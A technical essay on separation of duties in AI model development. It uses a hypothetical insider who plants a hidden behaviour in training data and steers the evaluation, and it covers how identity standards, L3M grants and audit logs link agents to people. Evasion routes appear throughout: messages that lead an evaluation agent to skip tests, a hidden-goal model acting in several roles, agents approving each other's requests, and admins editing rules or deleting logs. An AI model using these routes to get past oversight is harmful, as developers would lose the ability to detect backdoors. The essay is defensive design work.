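By the end, everyone has held all three roles, which a company-wide static rule would forbid. But no one has held two roles on the same run, so the history-based rule allows it. Everyone also stays in practice at all three kinds of work, and three people can keep three runs going at once.

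The arrangement fails if Chloe launches R18 from R17's final checkpoint instead of from scratch. R18's model then inherits whatever R17's model learned from the data Ana curated, and Ana is R18's evaluator. If she planted something in R17, she controls the report on the model that inherits it. Chloe did evaluate R17, but a checkpoint the company regards as an intermediate step may well get lighter tests than one it plans to release.

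To prevent this, the rule has to look at the whole ancestry of the model. The search for an evaluator for R18 then goes badly:

- Ana curated R17's data.
- Ben launched R17 and curated R18's data.
- Chloe launched R18.

All three have helped shape the model, so the team needs a fourth person. Alternatively, Ana could curate both runs, Ben could launch both and Chloe could evaluate both. They would rotate roles only when they next trained a model from scratch.

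Finance has a similar problem. Suppose one analyst can open the files of Oil Company A and a bank, and another can open those of Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first copies Oil Company A's secrets into the bank's files, the second can read them. Brewer and Nash prevent this by barring anyone who can read one company's confidential information from writing to another company's files. The equivalent for training would be to ban starting one run from another's checkpoint, which no developer would accept.

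*On the Chinese Wall Model* (Kessler, 1992) relaxes the restriction on writing and lets conflicts change, adding walls to block indirect flows. A developer could do something similar by merging the conflict classes of R17 and R18 when the training service loads R17's checkpoint. The merger might disqualify people the team assigned weeks earlier, as it does Ana, so the company should recheck eligibility when R18's evaluation starts. Reusing a dataset from an earlier run links the runs in the same way and needs the same treatment.

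With large models, a rule based on ancestry could bar almost everybody. A developer may start dozens of fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model, and anyone who curated data for that model would be ineligible to evaluate any of its descendants. The company could instead set a cut-off, treating the pretrained model as clean once an independent group has tested it thoroughly and counting only later work as a conflict. Brewer and Nash make a comparable exception, letting any analyst read information once all signs of the company it came from have been removed. The cut-off is riskier, because a planted behaviour that the independent group missed would pass into every later run, and whoever planted it would no longer be barred from evaluating those runs on that account.

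### What this costs a small team

It can be reasonable to limit each agent's access without also dividing the roles among different people. The person who starts the agents is usually honest, and a prompt injection or an agent that misunderstands its task is more likely than deliberate misuse. Limits on each agent contain the damage from both, whoever started it. A company should therefore still limit each agent even if it can't divide the roles among different people.

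Assigning roles to different people is a greater burden than the formula suggests, because the formula includes the number of people but not how much each has to know. Suppose six researchers have twelve runs in progress. If each researcher does everything on her own runs, she has to understand two. If a different person fills each of the three roles, there are 36 positions to fill, and each researcher works on six runs. If only evaluation has to be separate, there are 24 positions, and each researcher works on four runs. Agents do most of the work in all three arrangements, but when roles are separated, each researcher has to give sensible instructions for runs she knows less well and may have to wait for a colleague who is busy with another run.

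Absences are another problem. If Chloe falls ill during R17's evaluation, neither Ana nor Ben can replace her. Brewer and Nash discuss a similar case, in which management wants one analyst to take over a sick colleague's files. Whether he can do so depends on what he has already seen, which only a system that keeps his access history can check. A team that wants cover needs a spare person for each run who has had no part in it, which is hard to arrange when that person's skills would be useful on the run.

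A team of two can follow the narrower rule, with one person curating and launching and the other evaluating. A lone researcher can't follow either rule, but she could ask someone from another team to evaluate her run, which might be better practice anyway. The Frontier Model Forum describes separation of duties as dividing work so that no single person or team can carry out operations with a broad impact. Ana, Ben and Chloe share a manager and a deadline, so they might all prefer not to find a problem with R17. One evaluation group could serve many teams, which would also mean that each team didn't need its own evaluator.

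The company could also apply the strict rule only to important runs. Small experiments could proceed with limits on the agents only, as long as the release process blocked any checkpoint that came from one. It would also have to block the checkpoint's descendants, or Ana could plant a behaviour in an experiment and then persuade someone to start an important run from its checkpoint.

### Author and publisher in ContextNest

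A separation rule can easily leave the meaning of "user" open, as a recent specification for AI agents shows. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a store for the documents that agents consult, such as company policies and technical guides. Each version of a document is either a draft or published, and agents receive only published versions. In the store's "governed" mode, the principal who publishes a version must be different from its author, so even someone with the right to approve other people's documents cannot approve her own. The server enforces this when it changes the document's status, so a modified client program cannot bypass it.

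Suppose R17's curation agents follow a guide, kept in such a store, that explains which answers make good training examples. Ana asks one agent to write a new version that quietly favours flawed code in certain cases, then asks a second agent, which has permission to review documents, to publish it. The author and the publisher have different identities. If each agent counts as a principal, as it would under Saltzer and Schroeder's definition, the change satisfies the rule even though nobody but Ana has considered it.

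Sulpovar and colleagues probably mean the principals to be people. They write that the principals who govern documents are "typically identified by email", and that humans should remain accountable for what agents do with them. But the rule requires only two different principals, and an agent can have an email address. The specification leaves agent identity to future work, so it does not define whether two agents acting for one person count as one principal or two. An organisation that adopts it could resolve this by comparing the people behind the author and the publisher instead of their accounts.

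The specification has another gap even when every principal is a person. It records one author for each version, so if Ben is the recorded author of a guide that Ana mostly wrote, Ana may approve it. The separation rule is also off by default, because the default mode publishes new documents automatically. This suits someone who keeps notes for her own use, but a team that installs the store with its default settings has no separation of duties. The paper's experiments measure how well agents find the right documents and do not test the separation rule.

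### Collusion and unclear origins

Ana and Chloe can still deceive the company together even if the history records the right person for every agent. Separation of duties only prevents either of them from doing it alone. Ferraiolo and colleagues suggest making collusion less likely by giving the separate tasks to people with different skills or divergent interests, which is another argument for an evaluator from outside the team.

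Agents may make it easier to recruit an accomplice. In the past, Chloe would have had to leave out the incriminating test herself and would have known what she was doing. Now Ana can ask her to start an evaluation agent and paste in some instructions, and Chloe may think she is doing a busy colleague a small favor. The company could reduce this risk by requiring whoever starts an evaluation agent to write its instructions or choose them from an approved set, though it would be difficult to prove that Chloe hadn't copied hers from Ana.

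Three honest people might also use agents that run on the same model. If that model has a hidden goal, it takes part in curation, launching and evaluation, even though the records correctly show Ana, Ben and Chloe in separate roles. Combining the roles held by each model's agents, as well as those held by each person's, would reveal the overlap. The company could then use a different model for evaluation, preferably one from a different line of training.

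Ana may also get what she wants without asking any person. Suppose Chloe's evaluation agent reads the team's message channel, and Ana posts that one of the tests gives false alarms and the agent should skip it. If the agent complies, the history will look normal, with Ana in curation and Chloe in evaluation. This is the confused deputy problem again, and part of the solution is to treat anyone who instructs an agent as though they had started it. The system would then detect that Ana was acting in two roles and refuse the request.

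But Ana could report that the test is broken, without requesting anything, and let the agent draw its own conclusion. Colleagues ought to be able to report such problems, and if the company recorded every piece of information as an instruction, it would soon bar everyone from everything. It would do better to protect the decision itself by locking the list of required tests and having Chloe approve any change in person.

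Many teams also share an agent that any member can instruct. If five people use one curation agent for R17, recording only the person who started it leaves out the other four. Recording whoever sent the latest message is also unreliable, because the agent may still be following something it read earlier. The cautious solution is to count everyone who can instruct the agent as a curator of R17. None of the five can then evaluate the run, so the team must make sure from the start that its evaluator can't instruct the agent. A shared agent that could work in all three roles would disqualify everyone who used it, so the company should probably not allow one.

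A scheduled agent may have no obvious originator. Suppose Ana set up a job eight months ago that starts an evaluation agent whenever a run saves a new checkpoint, and she has since moved to curation. When R17 saves a checkpoint and the agent starts, the log might list the originator as the scheduler, Ben (who launched the run), or nobody. But the agent still follows Ana's instructions, so it acts for her, and she is now evaluating a model whose data she curated.

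The company could attribute a scheduled agent to whoever last changed its schedule or instructions, and have the launcher refuse to start one without a current owner. When an owner changes roles or leaves, someone eligible would have to read the instructions and take responsibility for them. If the new owner just clicked "accept" on a list of forty inherited jobs, the record would have their name in it, but the jobs would still follow instructions from Ana that the new owner hadn't read.

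## How identity standards record the person behind an agent

A company that counts roles by person has to know which person each agent works for. The launcher has this information when Ana asks for an agent, but the storage service has only the agent's token. The token that R17's curation agent received at 14:00 identified the agent, its permissions and its key, but not Ana. Several standards can record her name, but they differ in what happens to it when one agent starts another and in what a service may do with it.

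### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another. The new token can express either impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, the token gives the agent Ana's rights within some limits and names only Ana, so the storage service cannot tell the agent from Ana. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token names both Ana and the agent acting for her.

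To get a delegation token, the launcher sends the authorization server a subject token, which identifies Ana, and an actor token, which identifies the agent. The new token might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.lab.example",
  "aud": "https://storage.lab.example",
  "exp": 1791382200,
  "sub": "ana@lab.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://lab.example/r17/curation/7c2e"
  }
}
```

The outer `sub` (subject) identifies Ana, and `act` (actor) identifies her agent. The expiry time is in seconds since 1970. The token would also contain the permission entries and key fingerprint described earlier, which this example omits.

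Without the `act` field, this would be an impersonation token. The actor token is optional, and a request without one can produce only impersonation, so if a developer forgets it, the issued token won't name the agent. Including it doesn't guarantee delegation, because the authorization server's policy determines whether it issues a token with both names. A company that wants both names in its tokens has to configure its server to require them.

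The server should also authenticate the program requesting a token. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise anyone who steals a token can trade it for others. The optional `may_act` field in Ana's own token can name the party allowed to act for her. It would probably have to name the launcher, since she signs in before her agents exist.

Impersonation would be enough for the rule on conflicting roles, because every request from Ana's agents would have her name on it. It is also safer than giving an agent her password, since the token can be limited to a few permissions, a few minutes or even a single use. But like a shared login, it hides which agent did what, so the company might have to cut off Ana and all her agents to stop one agent.

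In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues identify the user in `sub` and the agent in `client_id`, and a service must use both when deciding whether to allow a request. This is enough for one agent acting for one person, but `client_id` holds only one identifier, so it can't record the other agents in a chain. A service that looks for the agent only in `act` would also miss it in such a token.

### Adding a sub-agent

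Suppose the curation agent starts a helper, `b41d`, to remove duplicates. The authorization server can issue the helper a token with one `act` field inside another:

```json
{
  "sub": "ana@lab.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://lab.example/r17/curation/b41d",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://lab.example/r17/curation/7c2e"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, here the helper, and each earlier actor is nested one level deeper. Ana stays in the top-level `sub` however long the chain gets.

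Under Section 4.1 of the standard, a service deciding whether to allow a request must consider only the top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors in this history are recorded only for information. The storage service may therefore refuse the helper's request because of who Ana is or who the helper is, but not because `7c2e` started the helper.

This mostly suits a rule about people, because Ana's name is in a field the service may use. However, it rules out one check a company might want. If a curation agent managed to start an evaluation agent, the token would show it, but the service that stores the held-out tests would have to ignore that information, so the launcher has to refuse such a request.

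The restriction causes more trouble when a person appears as an earlier actor. Suppose Chloe, R17's evaluator, is ill, and the company lets Ana stand in for her. Ana gets a token that lets her act for Chloe, then starts an evaluation agent, which gets this token:

| Field | Who it names | May a service use it to refuse access? |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | Chloe | yes |
| `act` | The evaluation agent | yes |
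| Nested `act` | Ana | no |

Ana curated R17's data, so she should have no part in its evaluation. But the service must base its decision on Chloe and the agent, and neither has curated anything. Software that follows the standard will therefore allow the request, even though the token accurately records what happened.

The company can prevent this one step earlier, when Ana first asks to act for Chloe. Ana is the current actor at that point, so the authorization server may consider her and refuse. After the agent starts, services that rely on the token can no longer prevent it.

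There is a reasonable case for ignoring earlier actors, because the chain is not very dependable. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard permits nested actors but has no interoperable rules for preserving, extending or checking the chain from one exchange to the next. One authorization server might keep every actor while another keeps only the latest. If access depended on the full chain, a server that dropped part of it could cause a request to be allowed when it should have been refused.

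### Tokens that do not name Ana

An agent can also request a token on its own behalf. Kasselman and colleagues describe doing this with OAuth's client credentials grant, in which the agent authenticates with its own certificate and no user takes part. R17's 14:00 token was issued this way.

This suits work that no one person requested, such as a nightly check for damaged files. It is also convenient for work that somebody requested, because Ana doesn't have to stay signed in and the services don't need to know anything about the staff. But if her curation, launching and evaluation agents each get a token this way, the tokens appear to belong to three unrelated agents.

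The company could still find Ana through the launcher's records, which pair `7c2e` with her, but a service would have to check those records for every request or rely on another component to do so. The launcher would also have to keep complete records, including for agents started by other agents. The draft requires an audit record to name the user only "when present", so a company could comply without recording Ana anywhere.

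A token with a `sub` field does not necessarily name a person either. Kasselman and colleagues allow the field to identify a system, such as a batch job, and NIST similarly wants an agent's identity tied to that of "the user or system" operating it. A scheduler's name would satisfy both, so `sub` could name the scheduler for the evaluation job that Ana set up eight months ago, and the token would not show her connection to the job. To count roles by person, the company must add its own requirement that `sub` identify a current employee for any agent working on R17.

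Recording Ana's name also helps when she loses her access. According to Jones and colleagues, token exchange is a one-time event that does not closely link the new token to the old one, so cancelling Ana's token does not generally cancel the ones her agents got in exchange for it. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that services subscribe to notices such as "this account is disabled" through the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework. A service that receives a notice must stop honouring the affected tokens without undue delay. However, a service can apply a notice about Ana to her agents only if their tokens or the company's records connect them to her.

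The draft also has a procedure for confirming sensitive requests. The authorization server can send a notification to the user's phone and wait for approval. A click in the agent's own window does not count as authorization unless the server confirms it. This protects Ana if a prompt injection has taken over her agent. It does not provide separation of duties, because the approver is the user the agent acts for. If Ana's evaluation agent requests a sensitive action, the approval request goes to Ana.

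### Giving each sub-agent no more than its parent

Naming the right person does not limit what a chain of agents can do. A common additional safeguard is narrowing, which means that an agent may pass on some or all of its permissions to a sub-agent but may not add any. If G(a) is the set of permissions that agent a holds, the rule for each new agent is:

G(child) ⊆ G(parent)

Repeating this step down the tree means that no descendant can have more than the agent at the top, or root.

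*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a program from Amazon that runs agents and enforces this rule. The program is written in Lean, a language in which programmers can state and prove mathematical properties of a program. If a change breaks one of the proofs, L3M won't build.

To start another agent, an L3M agent requests a list of permissions, called a grant, for the new agent. L3M compares the request with the parent's grant, which it looks up in a ledger that ordinary agents cannot edit. If the request includes anything the parent lacks, L3M refuses the whole request instead of trimming it. Refusing seems better, because an agent with a silently trimmed grant might fail halfway through its task without anyone knowing why. Eisenach and colleagues prove that a child's grant never exceeds its parent's when it is issued, and that no agent can issue a grant to itself.

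Extending the result to the whole tree turned out to be harder. The obvious claim, that every descendant's grant lies within the root's stored grant, is false, and the paper gives a counterexample. Each L3M agent has its own inbox and its own branches, which are separate lines of work in a shared Git repository. An agent can give its children access to these even though its stored grant does not list them. The theorem therefore adds them back. If a₁ to aₖ are the agents above d, and O(a) is agent a's own branches and mail, then:

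G(d) ⊆ G(root) ∪ O(a₁) ∪ … ∪ O(aₖ)

If one of the agents above d kept R17's dataset on its own branch, d could have access to the dataset even though the root's stored grant did not list it.

The proof also allows permissions to change after an agent starts. L3M compares a later grant with the permissions of whoever issues it, who may be the recipient's grandparent. Suppose a lead agent can read and write R17's dataset, gives its child read access only, and the child starts a helper with the same read access. The lead agent can later give the helper write access directly. The helper then has more access than its parent, but no more than the lead agent. The child's read-only limit therefore does not necessarily apply to the agents beneath it.

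People can also enlarge grants, and the theorem stops applying to the tree once a person's later grant enters the ledger. The `wild` permission includes a command line with no sandbox, so an agent that has it could edit its own grant or the ledger, with a review step as the only safeguard.

The theorems are about individual checks. Eisenach and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that the checks together make the whole system safe. Their argument also relies on software outside the proofs, including the Linux kernel, Git and the Lean compiler. They state these limits unusually precisely, so a company can more easily see what it would still have to check for itself.

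The experiments measured how L3M's restrictions affected the share of tasks agents solved. The team used 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and gave agents running on Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each. With a command line and no review, L3M agents solved 41.7 per cent of the tasks. With only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance, they solved 27.0 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Code, with its permission checks turned off, solved 59.5 per cent.

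The gap between L3M and Claude Code exists even when L3M agents have a command line, and Eisenach and colleagues say they have not yet tuned L3M for performance. The drop from 41.7 to 27.0 per cent is a better guide to how much restricting tools reduces performance. Neither comparison tested grants that narrow from parent to child, so the effect of narrowing itself is unknown.

### Three children of one grant

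Narrowing does not separate duties if Ana starts with permission for all three roles. Suppose her root agent has a grant covering R17's curation, launching and evaluation, and starts three children:

| Agent | Roles in its grant | Within its parent's grant? |
|---|---|---|
| Root agent | curation, launching, evaluation | set by a person |
| First child | curation | yes |
| Second child | launching | yes |
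| Third child | evaluation | yes |

Each child agent has fewer permissions than the root agent, as narrowing requires, and only one role, as least privilege recommends. Together, the children still hold all three roles, and Ana directs them all. She would not need a root agent with three roles if she could get a separate grant for each role.

Narrowing does make a rule about Ana easier to enforce, though. No agent can have a permission that its root grant lacks, so the agents' combined permissions can't exceed the root's either. If Ana's root grant includes curation and launching but not evaluation, none of the agents beneath it can evaluate R17. The company can then check each person's root grants instead of every agent. If someone has several root grants, the company has to check their combined permissions. It also has to control later grants, since those can add permissions.

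Somebody other than Ana also has to write her root grants, because L3M does not address the threat of an insider who writes her own. L3M is mainly meant to contain a model under an attacker's control, so it trusts the person who writes the root grant. If that person gives one agent both private source code and unrestricted network access, L3M "does not object".

L3M separates some duties, mostly between agents and people. An agent may edit a Makefile, a file of instructions for building software, but only a person can approve it, and any later edit cancels the approval. An agent can also propose changes to the standing instructions that other agents share, but only a person can publish them.

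In one of the paper's examples, an agent called `alice/meta` reads the logs of two reviewing agents and proposes better instructions for them. Alice reads and publishes the changes. This prevents an agent from changing the reviewers' instructions without a person's approval. But Alice is approving changes that her own agent wrote, so on R17 the same arrangement would let Ana approve instructions that her own agent wrote for the evaluation agent.

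L3M puts each agent's name beneath its parent's, so the child of `alice/main` might be named `alice/main/worker`. If a company made sure that every agent's name began with a person's name, anyone could see whose agent it was without following a chain of tokens.

Eisenach and colleagues also describe a pattern for limiting what one agent can tell another. A private agent can read a project's source code but has no network access. A research agent can use the network but cannot read the code. The two communicate only by mail. Let S be the source code, M everything the private agent writes to the research agent, padded to exactly k bytes, E everything the research agent sends out, and Z what is already public. Then:

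I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits

The first term is how much the research agent's traffic reveals about the code to someone who already knows Z. The research agent gets information about the code only through M, so its traffic can't reveal more about the code than M does. M can contain at most eight bits per byte. This limit holds only if there is no other route between the agents, such as the timing of letters. L3M does not yet enforce a budget for this.

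On R17, the held-out tests would take the place of the source code. If the evaluation agent could send the curation agent only 200 bytes, it could reveal at most 1,600 bits about the tests, which is too little to pass on the questions in bulk. But an insider who has tied a planted behaviour to one firm's name mainly needs to know whether the tests mention that firm, which takes only one bit to convey.

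Ana can also pass information between her agents herself, by asking her evaluation agent which firms the tests mention and telling her curation agent to avoid them. Closing the channels between the agents would not prevent this, because she talks to both. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that no permission controls what a person learns from a model or then pastes elsewhere.

### Where the standards stand

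RFC 8693 is an approved standard that a company can use today. Most of the work specific to agents is at an earlier stage.

An IETF working group called WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. The IETF's page for the document, last updated on 9 September 2026, lists `draft-ietf-wimse-aims` as its replacement. AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System, the draft's name for everything needed to identify agents and control their permissions. Adoption means the group will develop the text, not that the IETF has agreed on it. The July 2026 version was intended for "informational" status, so it was not a proposal for a new standard.

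Two other drafts try to fill gaps in how tokens describe a chain. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, April 2026) notes that existing specifications do not represent the actor consistently across token types and have no consistent way to classify actors. Classification matters for R17 because a service counting roles by person has to know whether `act` names a person or software, and the identifier alone may not show which.

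The June draft by Prasad and colleagues defines six ways to handle a chain of actors. Some disclose the whole chain to a service, while others disclose part of it or only the current actor. Disclosing less protects staff privacy and hides the company's internal structure, but gives the service less to check. The two drafts are individual submissions, not IETF working group documents, and will expire in November and December 2026 unless someone renews them.

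Transaction Tokens covers requests that pass between programs inside a service. The storage service may consist of several smaller programs, and if each passes the curation agent's access token to the next, a thief has more places to steal it. Instead, the service can exchange the access token for a transaction token, which contains the caller's identity and the details of one request. According to Kasselman and colleagues, nobody can use the transaction token as an access token, for a different request, or for the same request with altered details. NIST describes the specification as an attempt to carry information about permissions through chains of people and agents, so that authority shrinks with each delegation.

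This could keep Ana's name attached to a request until it reaches the program that writes the file. It would not show that she has taken on too many roles, because each token covers one transaction. Her curation on Monday and her evaluation on Friday would produce separate tokens, and each would look fine by itself.

The OpenID Foundation publishes standards for signing in and sharing identity information. Besides the Shared Signals Framework, they include Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, the procedure that would send the confirmation to Ana's phone. The foundation's Authorization API, known as AuthZEN, gives services a standard way to consult an external policy engine. The storage service could use it to check whether a request is allowed, and the engine could apply a rule about conflicting roles. But somebody would have to write the rule and give the engine Ana's history.

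NIST is still mostly gathering views for its project. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's description of a conference session on what NIST learned from them.

NIST has since released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. It now accepts feedback continuously instead of setting a deadline for each document. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI". The responses are meant to help NIST decide whether to build a demonstration or produce something else, but Identiverse describes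 a demonstration as already planned.

### Agent identity products

If NIST builds a demonstration, it should help companies that want to buy an identity system instead of assembling one. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026), a law firm's summary of the concept paper, NIST proposes to build working examples from commercially available technologies and publish a practical guide with the lessons learned. A test with one person and three conflicting agents would fit well in that guide.

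NIST reports that many vendors are building products that keep a register of agents, issue their credentials, handle delegation and manage policies. It says vendors and their customers agree that agents should have their own identities. It does not mention a product that compares the roles of all the agents belonging to one person, although a vendor might include that under managing policies.

In a comment beneath NIST's post, a representative of the vendor Atsign says its own product names each agent under "the person or role it works for", so that the log shows Alice's agent acting on her authority instead of Alice acting herself. The word "role" leaves the same gap as "system" does in the standards. An agent named under "R17 evaluation" may have a proper identity and a clear purpose, but its name doesn't show that it works for Ana.

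A buyer should check whether the product requires a named person for every agent, and what happens when that person leaves or changes jobs. With a named owner, people know whom to call if an agent goes wrong. But the owner may be the manager who pays for the agent rather than the person who instructs it, so the product would need to record both. The buyer should also try to start a curation agent and an evaluation agent for the same run from one person's account. If the product allows this, naming an owner for every agent doesn't ensure that different people control curation and evaluation.

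### The comparison left to the company

These standards let a company put Ana's name in a token where a service may use it, but they do not call for the company to compare the roles she holds through different agents. Jones and colleagues define how to express delegation but leave most questions of trust and policy to each organisation. Kasselman and colleagues leave the policy model out of their draft and recommend against standardising it there because it depends too much on each organisation's risks and regulations.

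That is partly reasonable. An IETF working group cannot know that curation conflicts with evaluation at one AI developer, or that a small team needs an exception. A standard could still require that an agent's token lead to a person, or define how to ask which roles that person already holds. Without such a standard, each company has to design its own check. On R17, the authorization server could carry it out whenever one of Ana's agents requests a token:

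1. Find the person in `sub`, and refuse if it does not name one.
2. Look up which stages she has already worked on, for R17 and for any earlier run it builds on.
3. Refuse if the requested role conflicts with any of them.
4. Otherwise, record the new role under her name and issue the token.

The identifier in `sub` refers to an account, and Ana may have more than one. Administrators often have an ordinary account and another with wider permissions. A program that compares identifiers as text will treat `ana@lab.example` and `ana-admin@lab.example` as different subjects, so the server has to match accounts to people, probably using personnel records.

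The authorization server is a better place for this check than the storage service because it handles requests for all three roles. Individual services may also receive different names for Ana. Jones and colleagues suggest putting as little personal data in tokens as possible, which can mean using a pseudonym. If Ana is `u-481` to the storage service and `u-927` to the evaluation service, neither service can link the two pseudonyms, but the authorization server can because it issued both.

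The server also has to run steps 2 to 4 as a single operation. Otherwise, if Ana requests a curation agent and an evaluation agent in the same second, the server could look up her history for both requests before recording either, and find no conflict.

Checking at this point has one drawback, because the server's records show that it issued a token but not whether the agent used it. To count only agents that made changes, the storage service would have to report each agent's first change to the server. Until then, the server would still need to hold the curation role in Ana's name, and release it if the token expired unused.

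## Who can change the roles, and what the logs can prove

The authorization server can refuse Ana a conflicting role on R17 only while the rule, the list of who may hold each role and the record of her past work are all correct. Somebody has to be able to change all three, because people change jobs and rules contain mistakes. Whoever can make those changes has more power over R17 than any agent working on it.

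### Six powers above the roles

The table gives one example of what a single insider could do with each administrative power.

| Power | What one insider could undo |
|---|---|
| Editing role definitions | Let the curation role edit evaluation reports, so that one agent can plant a behaviour and hide it |
| Assigning people to roles | Make Ana R17's evaluator as well as its curator, or give her a second account that the system treats as another person |
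| Running the launcher | Start an evaluation agent for Ana and record Chloe as its originating human |
| Holding the signing keys | Create a valid token for any agent, role and person without asking the authorization server |
| Changing the policy engine's rules | Switch off the rule against conflicting roles for ten minutes, then restore it |
| Deleting logs | Remove the evidence that anyone did any of these things |

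Each of the first five powers can get Ana past the checks on R17, and the services would accept her agents' tokens as genuine. Deleting logs doesn't give anyone access, but it makes the other powers much safer to abuse.

The launcher needs particular care because the company relies on it to learn who started each agent. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), when several agents work together, whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates them, is responsible for keeping their audit trails coherent. On R17 that is the launcher's operator, who could then give a false name for the person who started an agent and also keep the record of who started it. The authorization server can make this harder by accepting Chloe's name only with a fresh token from her own sign-in. But the launcher handles such a token whenever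 Chloe starts an agent, so a dishonest operator could wait for her next request and reuse the token.

Special hardware can keep anyone from copying a signing key, but an administrator with permission to use the key can still have the hardware sign a forged token. If every token has a serial number, the company can detect forged tokens by looking for any that its services accepted but the authorization server has no record of issuing.

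### What each defence assumes about people

The most basic defence is to stop agents from changing their own permissions. In L3M, Amazon's program for running agents, only a parent agent or a person can write an agent's grant. A person does this by editing a file and committing it to Git, which records the changes. Eisenach and colleagues deny the agent any access to the directory that holds the file. This protects against an agent under an attacker's control, but it assumes that the people who write grants are honest and careful.

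The restriction has to cover agents outside the three roles too. Many companies keep their access rules in a code repository. A coding agent that can edit that repository could widen R17's curation role without having worked on R17.

A second defence is to hash the rules. Jing's system hashes its policy gate and its 17-rule policy file when a version is final, and stores the hashes where the agent cannot write. Jing designed this to catch tampering by an agent, not by an administrator. An administrator who can both edit the file and replace its stored hash can change a rule without causing a mismatch, so different people should control the two. The policy engine should also check the file against its stored hash every time it loads the file, because a weekly check would miss a rule that an administrator removed on Monday and restored on Tuesday.

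The Frontier Model Forum's brief on foundational practices recommends quorum-based access for critical changes, which means two or more privileged administrators must cooperate to make them. According to the brief, this should reduce negligent errors as well as malicious acts. The approval screen should warn the second administrator if a change would let one role both alter a model and edit the report on it.

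A quorum depends on the two administrators being different people who judge independently, so it has to count people, not accounts or agents. According to an industry analysis quoted by Jing, a human cannot approve their own request, but agents can, "by routing through each other". Two colleagues who approve each other's requests all day may also stop reading them. Changes to the quorum's settings must also require a quorum, or one administrator could reduce the required number of approvals from two to one.

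One administrator should be able to shut down an agent or revoke its credentials alone, because waiting for a second person would be dangerous in an emergency. Changes that add permissions should require a second person's approval. An administrator could misuse the power to act alone, for example by shutting down Chloe's evaluation agent before it finishes, but the missing report would hold up the release.

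Logs need their own administrators. CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users* reproduces a control from NIST's security catalogue that lets only some privileged users manage the logs, because those who are themselves under audit may interfere with logging or alter the records. Open Security Architecture lists related controls from the same catalogue, including one that requires two people to move or delete log records. Another puts the logs on a machine with a different operating system from the one being logged, so an attacker who takes over that machine may be unable to take over the one with the logs. Neither control helps much if the people who manage the logs have a stake in R17, so nobody who works on the run should manage its logs.

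### An agent registry and a log

The Coalition for Secure AI proposes a registry that lists each agent's identifier and version, the identities it may use while running, whether it is active or revoked, its owner and its risk tier. A log then records each significant action, with these fields:

- the agent's ID and the subject ID, which identifies whom the agent acts for
- the tenant (the customer or division) and the environment
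- the resource and the action
- the decision to allow or deny it, with the reason
- the permissions used, the policy version and any attestation information
- a `correlation_id`, which links related events across agents in one workflow

The list has separate events for creating an agent, issuing a credential and granting a delegation, but none specifically for editing a role definition or a policy. A company that copied the list exactly could record every file Ana's agents wrote and still have no entry for the rule change that let them write those files. The policy version in each entry would at least show that some rule had changed. The Coalition also recommends keeping policies in a version-controlled store, so that someone can retrieve the rules in force at a given time.

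Surapani and colleagues recommend recording the chain of delegation as it stood at each call, not just the final token. They also warn that a complete log is a valuable target. On R17, the evaluation agent's entries could contain held-out test questions, which is another reason to keep the other agents from reading those entries.

### Reconstructing R17

Suppose R17's model turns out to write flawed code for one firm, and an investigator wants to know who could have caused it. The relevant log entries might look like this, with several fields left out:

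| Time | Agent ID | Subject ID | Action | Policy version | `correlation_id` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Oct, 14:03 | `curation/7c2e` | `ana` | Write to R17's dataset | 41 | `w-301` |
| 7 Oct, 14:06 | `curation/b41d` | `ana` | Write to R17's dataset | 41 | `w-301` |
| 8 Oct, 09:20 | `launching/3f90` | `ana` | Write R17's run configuration | 41 | `w-318` |
| 12 Oct, 16:45 | `evaluation/a6d8` | `ana` | Write R17's evaluation report | 42 | `w-344` |

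The investigator starts by searching for every action on R17's artefacts and finds four agents. Searching for agents with "R17" in their names would be less reliable, because an agent started for another run might also have had access to the dataset.

Next, the investigator traces each agent to a person. All four entries name Ana. The delegation events show that `7c2e` started `b41d` as a helper, but Ana is still the subject. If the entries used different accounts or pseudonyms for Ana, the investigator would first have to match them to her.

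Finally, she groups the actions by person and finds that Ana curated, launched and evaluated R17. This breaks the rule that whoever curates or launches a run may not evaluate it.

The investigator could not have found this from the `correlation_id` alone, because Ana started three separate workflows. The Coalition's sample query for reconstructing a delegation chain retrieves events with the same `correlation_id`, so it would return `7c2e` and `b41d` but neither of the other agents. Another sample query finds everything that agents did on one person's behalf, which is what the investigator needs, but it filters by `originating_principal`, which is not among the fields the Coalition says to log. A company would have to add that field or search by subject ID.

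The change from policy version 41 to 42 may explain why the authorization server gave Ana's evaluation agent a token. The investigator can retrieve and compare both versions. If version 42 dropped the rule for R17, she should find out who proposed the change and who approved it.

### The missing field that would hide Ana

Without the subject ID column, the same log would show four agents, each in one role, with nothing to connect them to one person. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues allows such a log if Ana's agents request tokens on their own behalf. The registry might not help either, because its owner field could name the platform team for every agent. The investigator would have to rely on the launcher's records and trust its operator to be honest.

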